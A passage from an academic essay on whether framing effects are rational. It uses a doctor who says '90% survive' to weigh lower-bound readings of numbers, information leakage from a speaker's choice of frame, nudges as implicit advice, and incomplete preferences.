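Stating both halves of the sure option also rules out a minimum. When Kühberger did this in 1995, the framing effect disappeared. When he described the sure option only by what would not happen ("400 people will not be saved" or "200 people will not die"), the effect reversed. The lower-bound reading predicts both results. It predicts the reversal because "at least 400 will not be saved" is worse than exactly 400, and "at least 200 will not die" is better than exactly 200. Mandel also stated both halves, and his participants then mostly reported reading the numbers as exact and showed no framing effect.

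These results don't favor the lower-bound reading over the attention explanation, however, because both predict that a full description will weaken the effect. DeKay derived the lower-bound reading's predictions for every combination of complete and incomplete options he tested. In its simplest form, the reading makes the same predictions as a theory that people just prefer options whose descriptions mention good outcomes to those whose descriptions mention bad ones.

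DeKay's own data suggest that the lower-bound reading is not a full explanation. When both options were described completely, 25% of people gambled in the gain frame and 35% in the loss frame. This ten-point gap was less than half the 24-point gap with the standard wording, but minimum readings can't account for it, because the descriptions specified the full outcomes. Most earlier studies of complete options had fewer than 100 participants, and DeKay thinks they may have missed a small effect by chance.

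The lower-bound reading can't explain everything that prospect theory was meant to explain. Someone offered a certain $240 has no reason to think the payment might be $300, yet people play safe with gains of money and take risks with losses. The reading may still play a part when someone forecasts deaths, where a minimum makes more sense. One of DeKay's scenarios is a closer test, since it concerned an investment with $15,000 at risk. The frame affected choices there even after he allowed for which outcomes each description mentioned. Minimum readings can't produce that effect, because they would shift the options equally in both frames.

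Probably some people hear a minimum and choose accordingly, while others are influenced by the frame even though they take the number as exact. Nobody has a good estimate of how many belong to each group. The doctor's sentence is also less like the disease problem than the debate tends to assume. In the closest of these experiments to the doctor's case, Claus and Walch asked students whether to give more money to a research team. When the students read that exactly 30 of its last 50 projects had succeeded, 92% approved, compared with 65% when they read that exactly 20 had failed. If patients respond the same way, most of the effect of "90% survive" does not come from hearing the number as a minimum.

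### Whether the listener is right to hear a minimum

Even if some people hear a number as a minimum, they may be misunderstanding the language. Fisher points out that Mandel's results explain people's choices but don't yet justify them. Someone who wrongly takes "200" to mean "at least 200" chooses sensibly given that belief, but shouldn't hold it.

Linguists disagree about what number words mean. On one view, associated with Laurence Horn and Stephen Levinson, "200" literally means at least 200, and the listener infers "exactly 200" because a speaker who knew of more survivors would have said so. Richard Breheny thinks "200" means exactly 200, though background knowledge can loosen that meaning. Bart Geurts thinks number words have both meanings, with the exact one usually dominant, while Robyn Carston thinks they have neither until the context supplies one. Fisher doesn't choose between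 these views, because on all of them one needs a further argument to show that a listener should settle on the minimum in a particular case.

In the disease problem, the context gives reasons to read the number either as exact or as a minimum. Readers are told to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates, which favours an exact reading. But estimates are uncertain, and the description of the sure programme leaves out the other 400 people while the description of the gamble covers everyone, so a reader could suspect that the fate of those 400 is unknown. Context can also lead readers to take the number as a maximum. In one version of the problem, there is only enough medicine for 200 people, and Mandel found that most readers took "200 will be saved" to mean at most 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. The sure option is then equally unattractive in both frames, which would explain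 why other researchers had found no framing effect with this story.

The patient has a fairly good reason to hear the doctor's figure of 90% as exact. The doctor obviously favours the operation, so she would have said if more than 90% of patients survived. If he still hears "at least 90%", he may be partly at fault.

### The duty to disclose

Yeo thinks the doctor does wrong even so. In *How treatment framing can mislead*, Yeo points out that nearly everyone in the ethical debate assumes the survival and mortality frames give patients the same numerical information. That assumption is false if many patients hear the number as a minimum. Patients reasonably expect a doctor to tell them the survival and death rates precisely, because few facts matter more to their decision. A doctor who gives only one figure leads many of them to think that rates the evidence has ruled out are still possible.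 She therefore breaches a duty to disclose relevant medical facts, and her framing is wrong unless she has a strong enough reason for it.

How badly the doctor misleads patients depends on how far above the minimum they think the true number might be. In an extreme case, a patient considers every number from the minimum up to 100 equally likely. He then expects an average of five deaths in 100 if he hears "90 survive" and 55 if he hears "10 die". Yeo thinks people may give much less weight to numbers far from the one they heard, which would make both errors smaller. But "10 die" leaves more room for error, so "90 survive", the sentence the doctor prefers, may be less misleading, though it still misleads patients in the direction she wants.

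She could also choose a better sentence, such as "exactly 90 in 100 survive" or "90 survive and 10 die." Yeo uses the fact that these fixes are so easy to answer the objection that doctors can't be responsible for everything patients infer. In Yeo's view, doctors needn't make sure that every patient ends up with a true belief, but they should prevent a reasonable and predictable misunderstanding if it takes only a word or two. Yeo responds to the failed replications in the same way, arguing that a reasonable suspicion that patients hear a minimum is enough when precaution takes so little effort. This is a persuasive case for changing the wording, but a much weaker one for blaming doctors who haven't changed it, since the suspicion rests on a few disputed experiments.

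"Exactly" has a drawback that Yeo doesn't discuss. The word is accurate for 100 past patients of whom 90 survived, but in a forecast it implies more precision than doctors can usually give. Giving both figures avoids the problem.

Yeo allows the doctor an exception if the one-sided figure is needed to prevent great harm or greatly increase the patient's autonomy, if it is reasonably effective, and if no honest method would work as well. The doctor will rarely meet the last condition, because she can usually just tell the patient why she recommends the operation.

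The philosopher Samuel Director has a reply to arguments of this kind. He says framing effects cannot be deceptive "by definition", because frames are logically equivalent ways of stating the same information with a different emphasis. Yeo answers that this definition doesn't settle whether a doctor may mention the survivors and leave out the dead if patients then draw a false conclusion. Yeo is right. If Director's definition covers what patients understand, then "90% survive", heard as a minimum, is not a frame, and his point doesn't apply to it. If it covers only the sentences themselves, they can be equivalent and still mislead.

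### A true sentence and a false belief

The patient goes wrong when he concludes that the survival rate may well be higher than 90 in 100, or that the doctor's evidence leaves this open. If she asked him how many patients in 100 die, he would now answer "ten at most, and probably fewer" instead of "ten." Hearing the number as a minimum doesn't by itself give him a false belief about the rate, because if exactly 90 in 100 survive, then at least 90 do.

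The patient has a false belief about the risk, and he got it from her. This explains what has gone wrong without a theory of faulty emotions or faulty attention. If she knows that patients hear the figure as a minimum and chooses it for that reason, she deceives him, although every word she says is true. If she knows only that "90% survive" gets more patients to agree, she doesn't intend the false belief. Yeo suggests that her framing may then be manipulation rather than deception, but leaves the classification open because the wrong done to the patient is much the same. It is plainer to say that she misleads him negligently, if she ought to have known how patients understand such figures.

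The charge of negligence also applies to the colleague who says "90% survive" from habit, though he seemed innocent of trickery because he wasn't trying to influence anyone. If his patients hear "at least 90%", they too agree to surgery with a false belief about the risk, and he could have prevented it as easily as she could.

Yeo accepts that the argument also has a limit, since it applies to framing effects only to the extent that misleading numbers cause them. Suppose the doctor says "exactly 90 in 100 survive, so ten die" and her patients still agree more often than they would if she put the deaths first. She has disclosed the risk, and they know it. Anyone who still thinks she is tricking them has to find a fault that doesn't depend on what they believe about the numbers.

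## What a speaker's choice of frame reveals

A patient who knows that exactly 90 in 100 people survive an operation and exactly ten die can still learn something from how his doctor describes it. If doctors tend to give the survival rate when they think well of an operation, her choice to give it is evidence of her opinion, which a sensible patient takes into account. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a speaker's choice between equivalent frames reveals something about the speaker's beliefs, attitudes or reference point, and they call this information leakage. If information leakage explains the framing effect, a patient who responds to the word "survive" may be responding to evidence, and his thinking may not be faulty.

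### Information equivalence

Any fact can be stated in endlessly many ways. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, 25% full, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that speakers don't choose among such descriptions at random. What they know and how they feel about the thing influence their choice, often without their noticing. A listener can therefore infer something about the speaker's knowledge or feelings from the wording.

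The argument can be made exact. Suppose a speaker will use either frame A or frame B, and let C be some circumstance that matters to the listener's decision, such as the doctor's being in favour of the operation. Suppose also that the speaker is more likely to use A when C holds than when it doesn't:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

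P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

C is more probable after the listener hears A than after he hears B. On hearing A, the listener multiplies the odds of C by P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C), which is greater than one. A speaker who doesn't use A uses B, so he is more likely to use B when C is false, and hearing B lowers the odds of C. This holds even if the two sentences give the same information about the operation.

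Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, A and B, because he also learns which one the speaker said. Whatever follows from A follows from B, but the fact that the speaker said A is not equivalent to the fact that he said B. They suspect that many framing researchers thought of themselves as simply giving participants a fact, when they were really speaking to them.

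Two frames are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Sher and McKenzie replace logical equivalence with information equivalence in the principle of description invariance, so that only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision. "90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent, but if a patient can infer something useful from the doctor's choice between them, he can respond to them differently without breaking any rule of rational choice.

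Unlike the old standard, the new one depends on what the listener already knows. If the doctor has told her patient that she recommends the operation, why, and how its survival rate compares with others, he may learn nothing more from her wording. The two sentences would then be information equivalent for him, and he would violate even the revised principle if he agreed after hearing one but refused after hearing the other.

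### How speakers choose

The formal argument shows only that a frame could carry information. That would matter little in practice if speakers chose their frames for reasons irrelevant to anyone's decision. Sher and McKenzie proposed that people tend to mention whichever part of a proportion is larger than some reference point, such as its usual or expected size.

Sher and McKenzie tested this with dice they had secretly weighted, some of them towards the rarer colour. Some participants had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had one with five black sides and one white. Each participant rolled the die six times and described the outcome. When it came up black three times and white three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described how often it had come up black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks in six rolls is more than one would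 expect from a die with one black side, but fewer than one would expect from a die with five.

In an earlier pencil-and-paper study, McKenzie and the psychologist Jonathan Nelson found the same tendency in descriptions of medical treatments. People were more likely to describe a treatment by its death rate when that rate was above the reference point than when it was below. So "90% survive" suggests that survival is better than usual for treatments of this kind, and "10% die" suggests that it is worse.

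Speakers also reveal whether they approve of what they are describing. The research team in Claus and Walch's experiment, with its 30 successes and 20 failures, comes from a 1989 study in which people gave the team more money when they read about its successes rather than its failures. Sher and McKenzie had participants describe a team instead. Half read about a superb team whose members were leaders in their fields and took on very difficult projects, with revolutionary successes and valiant failures. The other half read about a hopelessly incompetent team with the same success rate. All the participants then completed a report to a supervisor, in which one sentence could give either the successes or the failures. They were much more likely to give the successes when the team was superb.

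A reference point doesn't obviously explain this, because the better team also had the harder projects, so it wasn't clear what success rate to expect from either. Sher and McKenzie offer a broader principle, that people describe a thing by whatever stands out to them about it. They suspect, for instance, that people are more likely to give the win rate of a football team whose victories are dramatic and whose defeats are dull. They admit that this principle is vaguer than the one about reference points, but it explains why a favourable frame can work as an implicit recommendation. A speaker who admires a team has its successes in mind, and so mentions them.

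### What listeners hear

A signal affects a decision only if the listener picks it up. To test whether listeners do, Sher and McKenzie gave participants two clear cups, one full of water and one empty. "Just to get things started", they asked each participant to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. Both cups now fitted either description, but participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. The result was the same with quarters and three-quarters. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about, so they seem to have taken in the information without looking for it.

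Listeners also appear to know which descriptions are more informative. People usually describe a cup by how full it is, so "half empty" is an unusual description. McKenzie and colleagues report that listeners drew a firmer conclusion about the cup's earlier state from "half empty" than from "half full". In a medical version, participants were more likely to think an old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate than when they read that it had a 50% mortality rate.

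These results leave open whether such inferences cause framing effects or just accompany them. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 study that tested this with a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player as more valuable after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A second group estimated how many shots a typical player makes, and gave lower estimates after reading "made". A third group read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%, along with a second-group participant's estimate for the typical player. The original frame could affect this group only through that estimate. They still valued the player more when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", and the difference was similar to the one in the first group.

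So the inference is enough to produce the effect, but that doesn't prove the effect usually comes from it. The study's second experiment comes closer to showing that it does. People who know a lot about basketball already know how often players score, so they don't need to guess from the wording, and the frame influenced them much less. A medical frame affected them as much as it affected everyone else, so they weren't harder to influence in general. The alternative explanation, that "made" just brings good things to mind, would need the extra assumption that expertise weakens this association.

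Sher and McKenzie found a parallel in how people test hypotheses. "If a person has personality type Y, then they have genotype B" is logically equivalent to "if a person has genotype A, then they have personality type X", provided that everyone has either A or B and either X or Y. Yet people who hear the first version think a person with Y and B supports it best, while people who hear the second prefer a person with X and A. These preferences are sensible if speakers tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare things, as the evidence suggests they do, because a rare match is stronger evidence than a common one. For example, finding a person with both dwarfism and eleven fingers is better evidence that the two conditions are linked than finding a person with neither. When the experimenters used realistic examples and reminded participants which events were rare, the effect of the wording virtually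 disappeared.

The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" is meant to be fair, but it treats boys as the standard and girls as the group that measures up to it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, provide more recent evidence from experiments with 1,593 people. Some read a report containing sentences like this, and others read it with the two groups in the opposite order. To avoid an existing stereotype, one experiment compared children from Wyoming with children from Montana. When the report said that Wyoming's children did as well as Montana's, 65% of readers judged the Montana children naturally better at mathematics, compared with 43% when it said that Montana's did as well as Wyoming's.

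Holmes and colleagues also measured how good each person was at this kind of inference. Participants read about journalists reporting that two invented peoples had performed equally well. They had to predict which sentence a journalist would write given his belief, or infer from a sentence which group he thought was better. Those who did well on this test were more likely to be influenced by the frame in the mathematics report. This is a problem for the view that framing effects are a failure to think. However, the sentence in that report compares groups rather than giving a survival rate, and the same people might not do especially well with proportions.

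Most researchers assume that listeners infer the reference point from the speaker's choice of words. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, asks whether it might instead be part of what the words mean. The difference matters if the doctor says "90% survive" about an unusually dangerous operation. If her words merely suggest that the rate is good by the usual standard, she has said nothing false. If the comparison is part of what they mean, she has come much closer to lying, and her two sentences are not fully equivalent.

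### The disease problem

Almost all this evidence concerns attribute frames, where the speaker describes one thing. Sher and McKenzie wrote "we do not know" about whether leakage matters in risky-choice problems such as the one about the disease, though they ran some preliminary experiments.

In one experiment, participants read full descriptions of both programmes, which gave the number of people who would be saved and the number who would die. Each participant was told to persuade someone to choose a particular programme, and chose whether to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved or deaths. Those arguing for the sure programme were more likely to pick "saved" than those arguing for the gamble. Sher and McKenzie thought this task too artificial to show how people normally talk, since participants may have been working out which wording would succeed.

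In another experiment, participants were not asked to persuade anyone. They read the full descriptions, said which programme they preferred, and then completed sentences describing the programmes to a committee that would choose between them. Whichever programme they preferred, most people described the gamble in mixed terms, as a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 will die. But their descriptions of the sure programme depended on their preference. Of those who preferred it, 81% wrote that 200 people would be saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

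A committee member could learn something from this. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the speaker prefers either programme. Out of 100 speakers who prefer the sure programme, 81 would say "saved", and out of 100 who prefer the gamble, 48 would. So among the 129 who say "saved", 81 prefer the sure programme:

P(prefers sure programme | "saved") = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 0.63

The other 19 and 52 speakers say "die", which gives

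P(prefers sure programme | "die") = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52) ≈ 0.27

Hearing "saved" raises the probability from 50% to about 63%, and hearing "die" lowers it to about 27%. "Die" is more revealing because fewer people use it. By the same calculation, a listener who heard someone report the black rolls in the dice experiment could go from 50% to about 70% confident that black was the rare colour.

These shifts are moderate, and a committee that trusted the speaker's judgment could reasonably give them some weight. But they don't explain the original disease experiment. Each group in that experiment read about both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, whereas the speakers in the committee experiment mostly gave the gamble a mixed description. To explain the original result by leakage, researchers would have to show that people who describe *both* options in terms of lives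 saved tend to favour the sure one, and that this tendency justifies listeners' choices. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had established this. The lung cancer experiment has the same problem, because its respondents read either survival figures for both treatments or mortality figures for both.

The doctor describes a single operation by a single rate, so the better-supported part of the theory applies to her.

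### A speaker who always says "saved"

The committee member's inference was sound because speakers who preferred different programmes chose their words differently. Suppose she now hears from a man who always says "saved", whether he favours the sure programme or the gamble. His choice of word carries no information about his preference, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she doesn't know this about him and reasons as before, she will arrive at 63%. She will have been misled, even though her calculation is correct and he has said nothing false about the programme.

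Speakers who always say "saved", whatever they prefer, make the word less informative when anyone uses it. Suppose half of all speakers do this and the other half behave like those in the experiment. Then 90.5% of those who prefer the sure programme say "saved", as do 74% of those who prefer the gamble. A listener who knows these figures, and who starts out thinking the two preferences equally likely, should raise the probability that the speaker prefers the sure programme only from 50% to 55% on hearing "saved". "Die" remains as informative as before, because only the other half ever say it. In a hospital where most doctors routinely give survival rates, a patient would learn little from a doctor's choice to say "90% survive" and more from a choice to say "10% die".

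The wording in a framing experiment is also this kind of empty signal, because the experimenter assigns it at random. Participants who take "75% lean" to mean that the beef is leaner than most are drawing a conclusion the label doesn't support. They can't know that the wording is random, and they are relying on a habit that usually leads them to the right conclusion.

People can stop drawing inferences from a speaker's frame when they have reason to be suspicious. In Leong and McKenzie's *Friend or Foe?* (2018), 73 pairs of students played a game in which a messenger chose a frame and a guesser tried to infer the reference point from it. In the first 16 rounds, both players scored a point when the guess was right. Messengers chose frames that fitted the reference point, and guessers drew the corresponding inferences. In the next 16 rounds, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong.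 Messengers' frames no longer followed the reference point, and guessers no longer drew systematically different conclusions from different frames. Leong and McKenzie infer that framing-based policies may fail when the policymaker's interests conflict with those of the people choosing.

That is some protection, but the players had been told how the scoring worked. A patient usually assumes that his doctor is on his side, so he has no reason to discount her words. Someone who wants to exploit the signal therefore does best with people who trust him. The persuasion experiment suggests that exploiting it would not be hard, since participants who were given a side to argue for picked the wording that helped their case without any training.

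Whether the doctor in the original example misleads her patient depends on what he infers. She says "90% survive" because she wants him to have the operation. If he concludes that she favours it, he has correctly inferred her opinion from her deliberate choice of words. If he concludes that 90% is a high survival rate for this kind of operation, he may be wrong, because the normal rate could be 97%. He could draw both conclusions from the same sentence, and she would be responsible for both. Her colleague who always says "90% survive" from habit misleads patients in another way, because they may hear a recommendation he never meant to give.

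Her reasons for favouring the operation matter too. Suppose she wants him to agree because the hospital pays her for each one she performs. He still infers her preference correctly, but he wrongly takes it as a sign that the operation would be good for him.

### Frames as advice

If listeners treat a frame as a hint about what the speaker thinks, choosing one may be closer to giving advice than to exploiting a weakness. The philosopher Neil Levy defends nudges in general in a similar way, against the objection that they bypass a person's ability to reason. He argues that most nudges work by giving people reasons, which they may respond to without noticing. One of his examples is a favourable frame, which he thinks people hear as an implicit recommendation. Nobody thinks a choice is irrational merely because the person wouldn't have made it without a recommendation, and Levy sees no reason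 to judge a tacit recommendation more harshly.

There is evidence that people interpret other nudges this way. Sher and McKenzie describe studies of defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. When organ donation was the default, participants were more likely to infer that policymakers thought people ought to donate. Participants also treated automatic enrolment in a pension plan as financial advice. Hurshman (2026), in *Nudging as Informing*, discusses the idea in medicine, where some have proposed that physicians nudge patients to promote the patients' well-being.

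*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) opens with an example close to the doctor's case. A surgeon wants to remove a growth from a patient's throat. She suspects that he will give too much weight to the pain of recovery and the long period with a feeding tube, so she considers telling him that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still have it. She would tell him about the tube and the pain either way. On Levy's view, her wording gives him an additional reason, which is that a competent surgeon thinks the operation is worth having.

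Parmer is sympathetic to Levy but doubts that his argument succeeds as it stands. An influence can draw attention to something that isn't a good reason, as when a tobacco advertisement shows that some attractive people smoke. Levy would say that the mental process involved is meant to respond to reasons but has misfired here. Parmer replies that this is hard to assess without knowing much more about how such processes work, and that calling them fast, effortless and unconscious describes only their symptoms.

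A more direct problem for the defence is that frames are easy to fake, and this remains a problem even if Levy is right about the psychology. A frame can give the listener a reason without giving him a good one. Lies also work through reasoning. Someone who believes a false weather report and takes an umbrella has reasoned well. Levy accepts this, and says that a badly designed nudge undermines people's autonomy as a lie does, by giving them bad reasons. Parmer goes further and argues that a designer can use people's good reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own ends. A patient who sensibly gives weight to his doctor's apparent opinion can be easier to steer than a careless one, who might miss the hint.

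Even a sincere hint is a poorer kind of advice than an open recommendation. If the doctor says "I think you should have the operation", her patient knows he is being advised and can ask for her reasons, or whether she would say the same to her own brother. If she says only "90% survive", he may respond as the people with the cups did, without realising that he has inferred anything. He would then be following advice without knowing it, so he wouldn't think to question it.

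## Whether a choice that depends on the frame is a mistake

Suppose the patient takes the doctor's figure as exact and already knows that she favours the operation, so he learns nothing new from her wording. If he would agree after hearing "90% survive" but refuse after hearing "10% die", he seems to have made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought he had, and treated description invariance as a condition that any theory of rational choice must meet. Because people violate it so often, the two concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate" (quoted by McKenzie and colleagues).

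The argument needs two assumptions, which McKenzie and colleagues spell out. One is that the wording carries no relevant information. The other is that the patient's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options he either prefers one or finds them exactly equal in value. If both assumptions hold and he doesn't value having the operation and refusing it equally, the same choice is better by his own values whichever sentence he hears, so at least one of his two answers must be wrong.

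Two options are rarely exactly equal, because the slightest improvement to either would break the tie. The disease problem is an exception, since both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about that average could choose according to the wording without making a mistake. But if the sure programme saved 201 people, she would have to choose it under either wording.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which answer is wrong. If the two groups in the 1981 disease experiment were alike, the 50-point gap between them means that at least half the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Perhaps those students would all have chosen wrongly when they read about lives saved, or all when they read about deaths, or some in each case. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, said an obvious question is which way of looking at such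 a problem is right.

If the operation is better by the patient's own values, refusing it after hearing "10% die" would have been a mistake, and the doctor's wording kept him from making it. To show that she led him into a mistake, her critic would have to show that refusing was the better choice for him.

### Preferences with gaps

The assumption that a person's preferences are complete is stronger than it looks. It implies that for every hat there is an exact price, down to a fraction of a cent, at which she would be indifferent between the hat and the money. McKenzie and colleagues find no evidence that people have such exact values and no good argument that they should. A person might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having a more precise opinion.

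They give an example with two scores. Someone cares about the first score between two and three times as much as the second, but has no view on where in that range the right figure lies. To give the scores a meaning, suppose the first measures how long a treatment lets a patient live, and the second how comfortable he will be. If *w* is the weight of the first score relative to the second, a treatment with scores (x, y) has the value

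V = w · x + y, where w can be anything from 2 to 3

The table compares three treatments at the ends and the middle of this range.

| Weight of the first score | (5, 5) | (4, 6) | (4, 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |

The treatment (5, 5) beats (4, 6) at every weight, so the patient's values rank it higher. But they don't rank it against (4, 7.5), which scores higher at a weight of 2 and lower at a weight of 3. He isn't indifferent between these two either, because if he were, a small improvement to one would make him prefer it. If the comfort score rose from 7.5 to 7.6, that treatment would still lose at a weight of 3, by 20 to 19.6. Any comfort score between 7 and 8 leaves the two unranked.

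Suppose one description makes him think about comfort, so he picks (4, 7.5), and an equivalent description makes him think about survival, so he picks (5, 5). His choice depends on the frame, but neither choice is a mistake, because his values rank neither option below the other. It would be a mistake if a frame led him to choose (4, 6) over (5, 5).

This reply shows that a framing effect can be harmless, but it doesn't explain why the effect happens. If people's values simply didn't favor either option in the disease problem, one might expect their choices to split the same way under both wordings. They don't, so something else must be influencing the choice, such as a shifted reference point or a change in what people pay attention to. The reply also depends on facts about the chooser, and McKenzie and colleagues stress that an experimenter rarely knows which option is best for a participant.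 That makes it hard to prove either that a framing effect involved a mistake or that it didn't.

Gaps in a person's preferences don't excuse every combination of choices. Most people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and also took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they give a 25% chance of ending up $240 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $760 behind. The two rejected options would have given a 25% chance of being $250 ahead and a 75% chance of being $750 behind, which is $10 better in either case. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choosing the worse combination is an error, but they doubt that people face such carefully constructed problems outside the laboratory. A patient deciding about one operation, for example, isn't combining two choices in this way.

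### Macbeth and the murder of the king

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects that look much worse. He argues that a person can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even knowing that the outcome is the same. One of his examples is Macbeth, who can either kill his guest, King Duncan, or let him live. In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn (2024) recounts that Macbeth would rather fulfill his double duty to Duncan than murder the king. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution to make a prophecy come true. But he knows that taking the throne means murdering the king, and that fulfilling his duty means backing away.

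Bermúdez thinks that different descriptions bring out different reasons, and that some of these reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the description. Someone who responds to all of them may therefore have conflicting preferences, which Bermúdez calls quasi-cyclical. He thinks this can be the right response to a complicated situation.

Dohrn's main objection relies on a standard that Bermúdez accepts. Bermúdez agrees that it is irrational to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because whatever someone with those preferences chooses, she would rather have something else. Macbeth is in the same position, since whether or not he kills Duncan, there is a description under which he prefers an alternative. Dohrn grants that it may be rational for Macbeth to look at the murder in both ways while he deliberates, but objects that preferences are supposed to guide action and Macbeth's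 can't.

Macbeth might act on whichever description is uppermost in his mind. Dohrn replies that his decision would then depend on an accident. But if there is some way to work out which description *ought* to be uppermost, Macbeth should use it, and the conflicting preferences play no further part in his decision. The first half of this reply matters for the doctor because she chose which description would be uppermost, so it is not an accident.

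Dohrn also doubts that Macbeth has these preferences. Macbeth may only have conflicting desires and act on one of them. Bermúdez cites regret as a sign that someone still has the preference they acted against, but Macbeth could regret the murder because his preferences have changed, or because he still has a desire that he overrode. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects to Bermúdez's claim that people have preferences about outcomes as described, and not about outcomes themselves. The people in Bermúdez's examples know that both descriptions fit one outcome. They can evidently think about that outcome apart from either description, so it is hard to see why their preferences should be confined to the descriptions.

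These objections seem right to me as far as rational *preferences* go, though much of Bermúdez's case survives without them.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, restate the point in terms of gaps in a person's preferences. They use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He ranks the options one way as a son and the opposite way as a citizen, and he has no higher principle that settles the conflict. He has to look at the choice from both sides to understand it. If a description makes one side more vivid and he acts on it, his values don't rule out the option he chose. Sher and McKenzie admit that decision theory has little to offer on how he *should* combine the two sets of duties.

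However, this defence doesn't easily apply to the doctor's sentence, because "90% survive" and "10% die" contain no moral judgments, unlike "murdering the king" and "bravely taking the throne", which contain opposite ones. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez doesn't use his argument to explain simple risky-choice effects. His argument could perhaps extend to the disease problem, where someone might want to guarantee that some people live or to keep a chance that everyone does.

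The defence also works better for people who consider more than one description. Dohrn offers Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, as a better example than Macbeth. Valjean can give himself up to save a man who faces punishment for Valjean's past offences, or stay hidden and keep supporting a town that depends on him. He spends a night describing the choice to himself in different ways. The doctor's patient hears only one sentence before signing a form. If looking at a decision from several sides makes a framing effect rational, the doctor would have given him more chance to do that by stating both rates.

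### Choosers who don't see the equivalence

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, keeps the principle but limits who it applies to. Her first example is a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline but is unimpressed by some legal defences he attributes to Tully. He rates one man's oratory differently under two names because he doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man, so he isn't being inconsistent.

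Not knowing that two descriptions are equivalent isn't always enough to excuse judging them differently, though. Fisher imagines a customer who has tried on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy, a prestigious brand, made it. She would rate the fit higher if a shop assistant asked about "the Givenchy one" than if the assistant asked about "the yellow one". She didn't know that both descriptions referred to the same dress, but a label has no bearing on how well a dress fits, so her higher rating is just snobbery. Different judgments are reasonable only if the person thinks that the descriptions might apply to different things, or to the same thing in different circumstances, and that difference would justify the different judgments.

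Minimum readings and inferences about the speaker both meet this test. Either can give a listener a reason to think better of a basketball player who "made 40% of his shots" than of one who "missed 60%".

Tversky and Kahneman could reply by pointing to their own test of equivalence, which is what the chooser would say on reflection. Most people shown both sentences about the player would presumably agree that they report the same performance, so by that test their earlier ratings were inconsistent. Fisher objects that comparing two sentences is a different task from responding to one. People may read "40%" as a minimum when it stands alone and as exact when it appears beside "60%", without noticing the change. If so, their later reading does not count for more than the earlier one. She presents this as a possibility that needs testing, and it does, because people who changed their reading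 without noticing would look just like people who had been inconsistent.

Fisher's principle excuses fewer people than one might expect. It does not excuse the patient described at the start, who takes the figure as exact and learns nothing from the wording. It also does not readily explain the ten-point gap that DeKay found when both options in a risky choice were fully described. For the principle to explain that gap, people would have to be inferring something else from the wording, and nobody has yet identified what.

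A person can be rational in Fisher's sense and still be tricked. By her argument, the patient who hears "at least 90%" is not incoherent, but he has still been misled.

### What people say about their own choices

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who give conflicting answers to the disease problem are usually puzzled by the conflict and wish to be consistent. In 2002 Kahneman went further, writing that people who show framing effects wish their minds could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues point out that neither claim came with any data, even though both men had left the chooser to decide whether two problems are the same.

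Frisch's 1989 study supports them on the disease problem. She gave 31 students both versions, separated by other problems, and had them state their choice on a ten-point scale. She then showed them the versions together and asked whether people should treat the two the same way. Although 65% had responded differently to the two versions, only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. The students did think some other differences should matter. When asked how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, 77% gave a higher number if they had already paid to join a club, and 80% said the payment *should* matter, though economists usually call it an error to let it. Describing a price difference as a credit card surcharge or a cash discount produced no framing effect in her study, and nobody thought the two deserved different treatment.

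Her 1993 results were more mixed. McKenzie and colleagues report that, of the participants who showed a framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment but only 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same. The other 31% and 53% didn't regard their inconsistency as an error. The two studies disagree, although these percentages aren't directly comparable with the 10% from 1989 because they leave out people who answered consistently. Even if every student in that 10% had been inconsistent, they would have made up only about 15% of the inconsistent students.

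McKenzie and colleagues describe three experiments that they had not yet published in full. They asked people for their views and also gave them arguments for and against invariance, on the theory that people who understand a sound principle better should accept it more.

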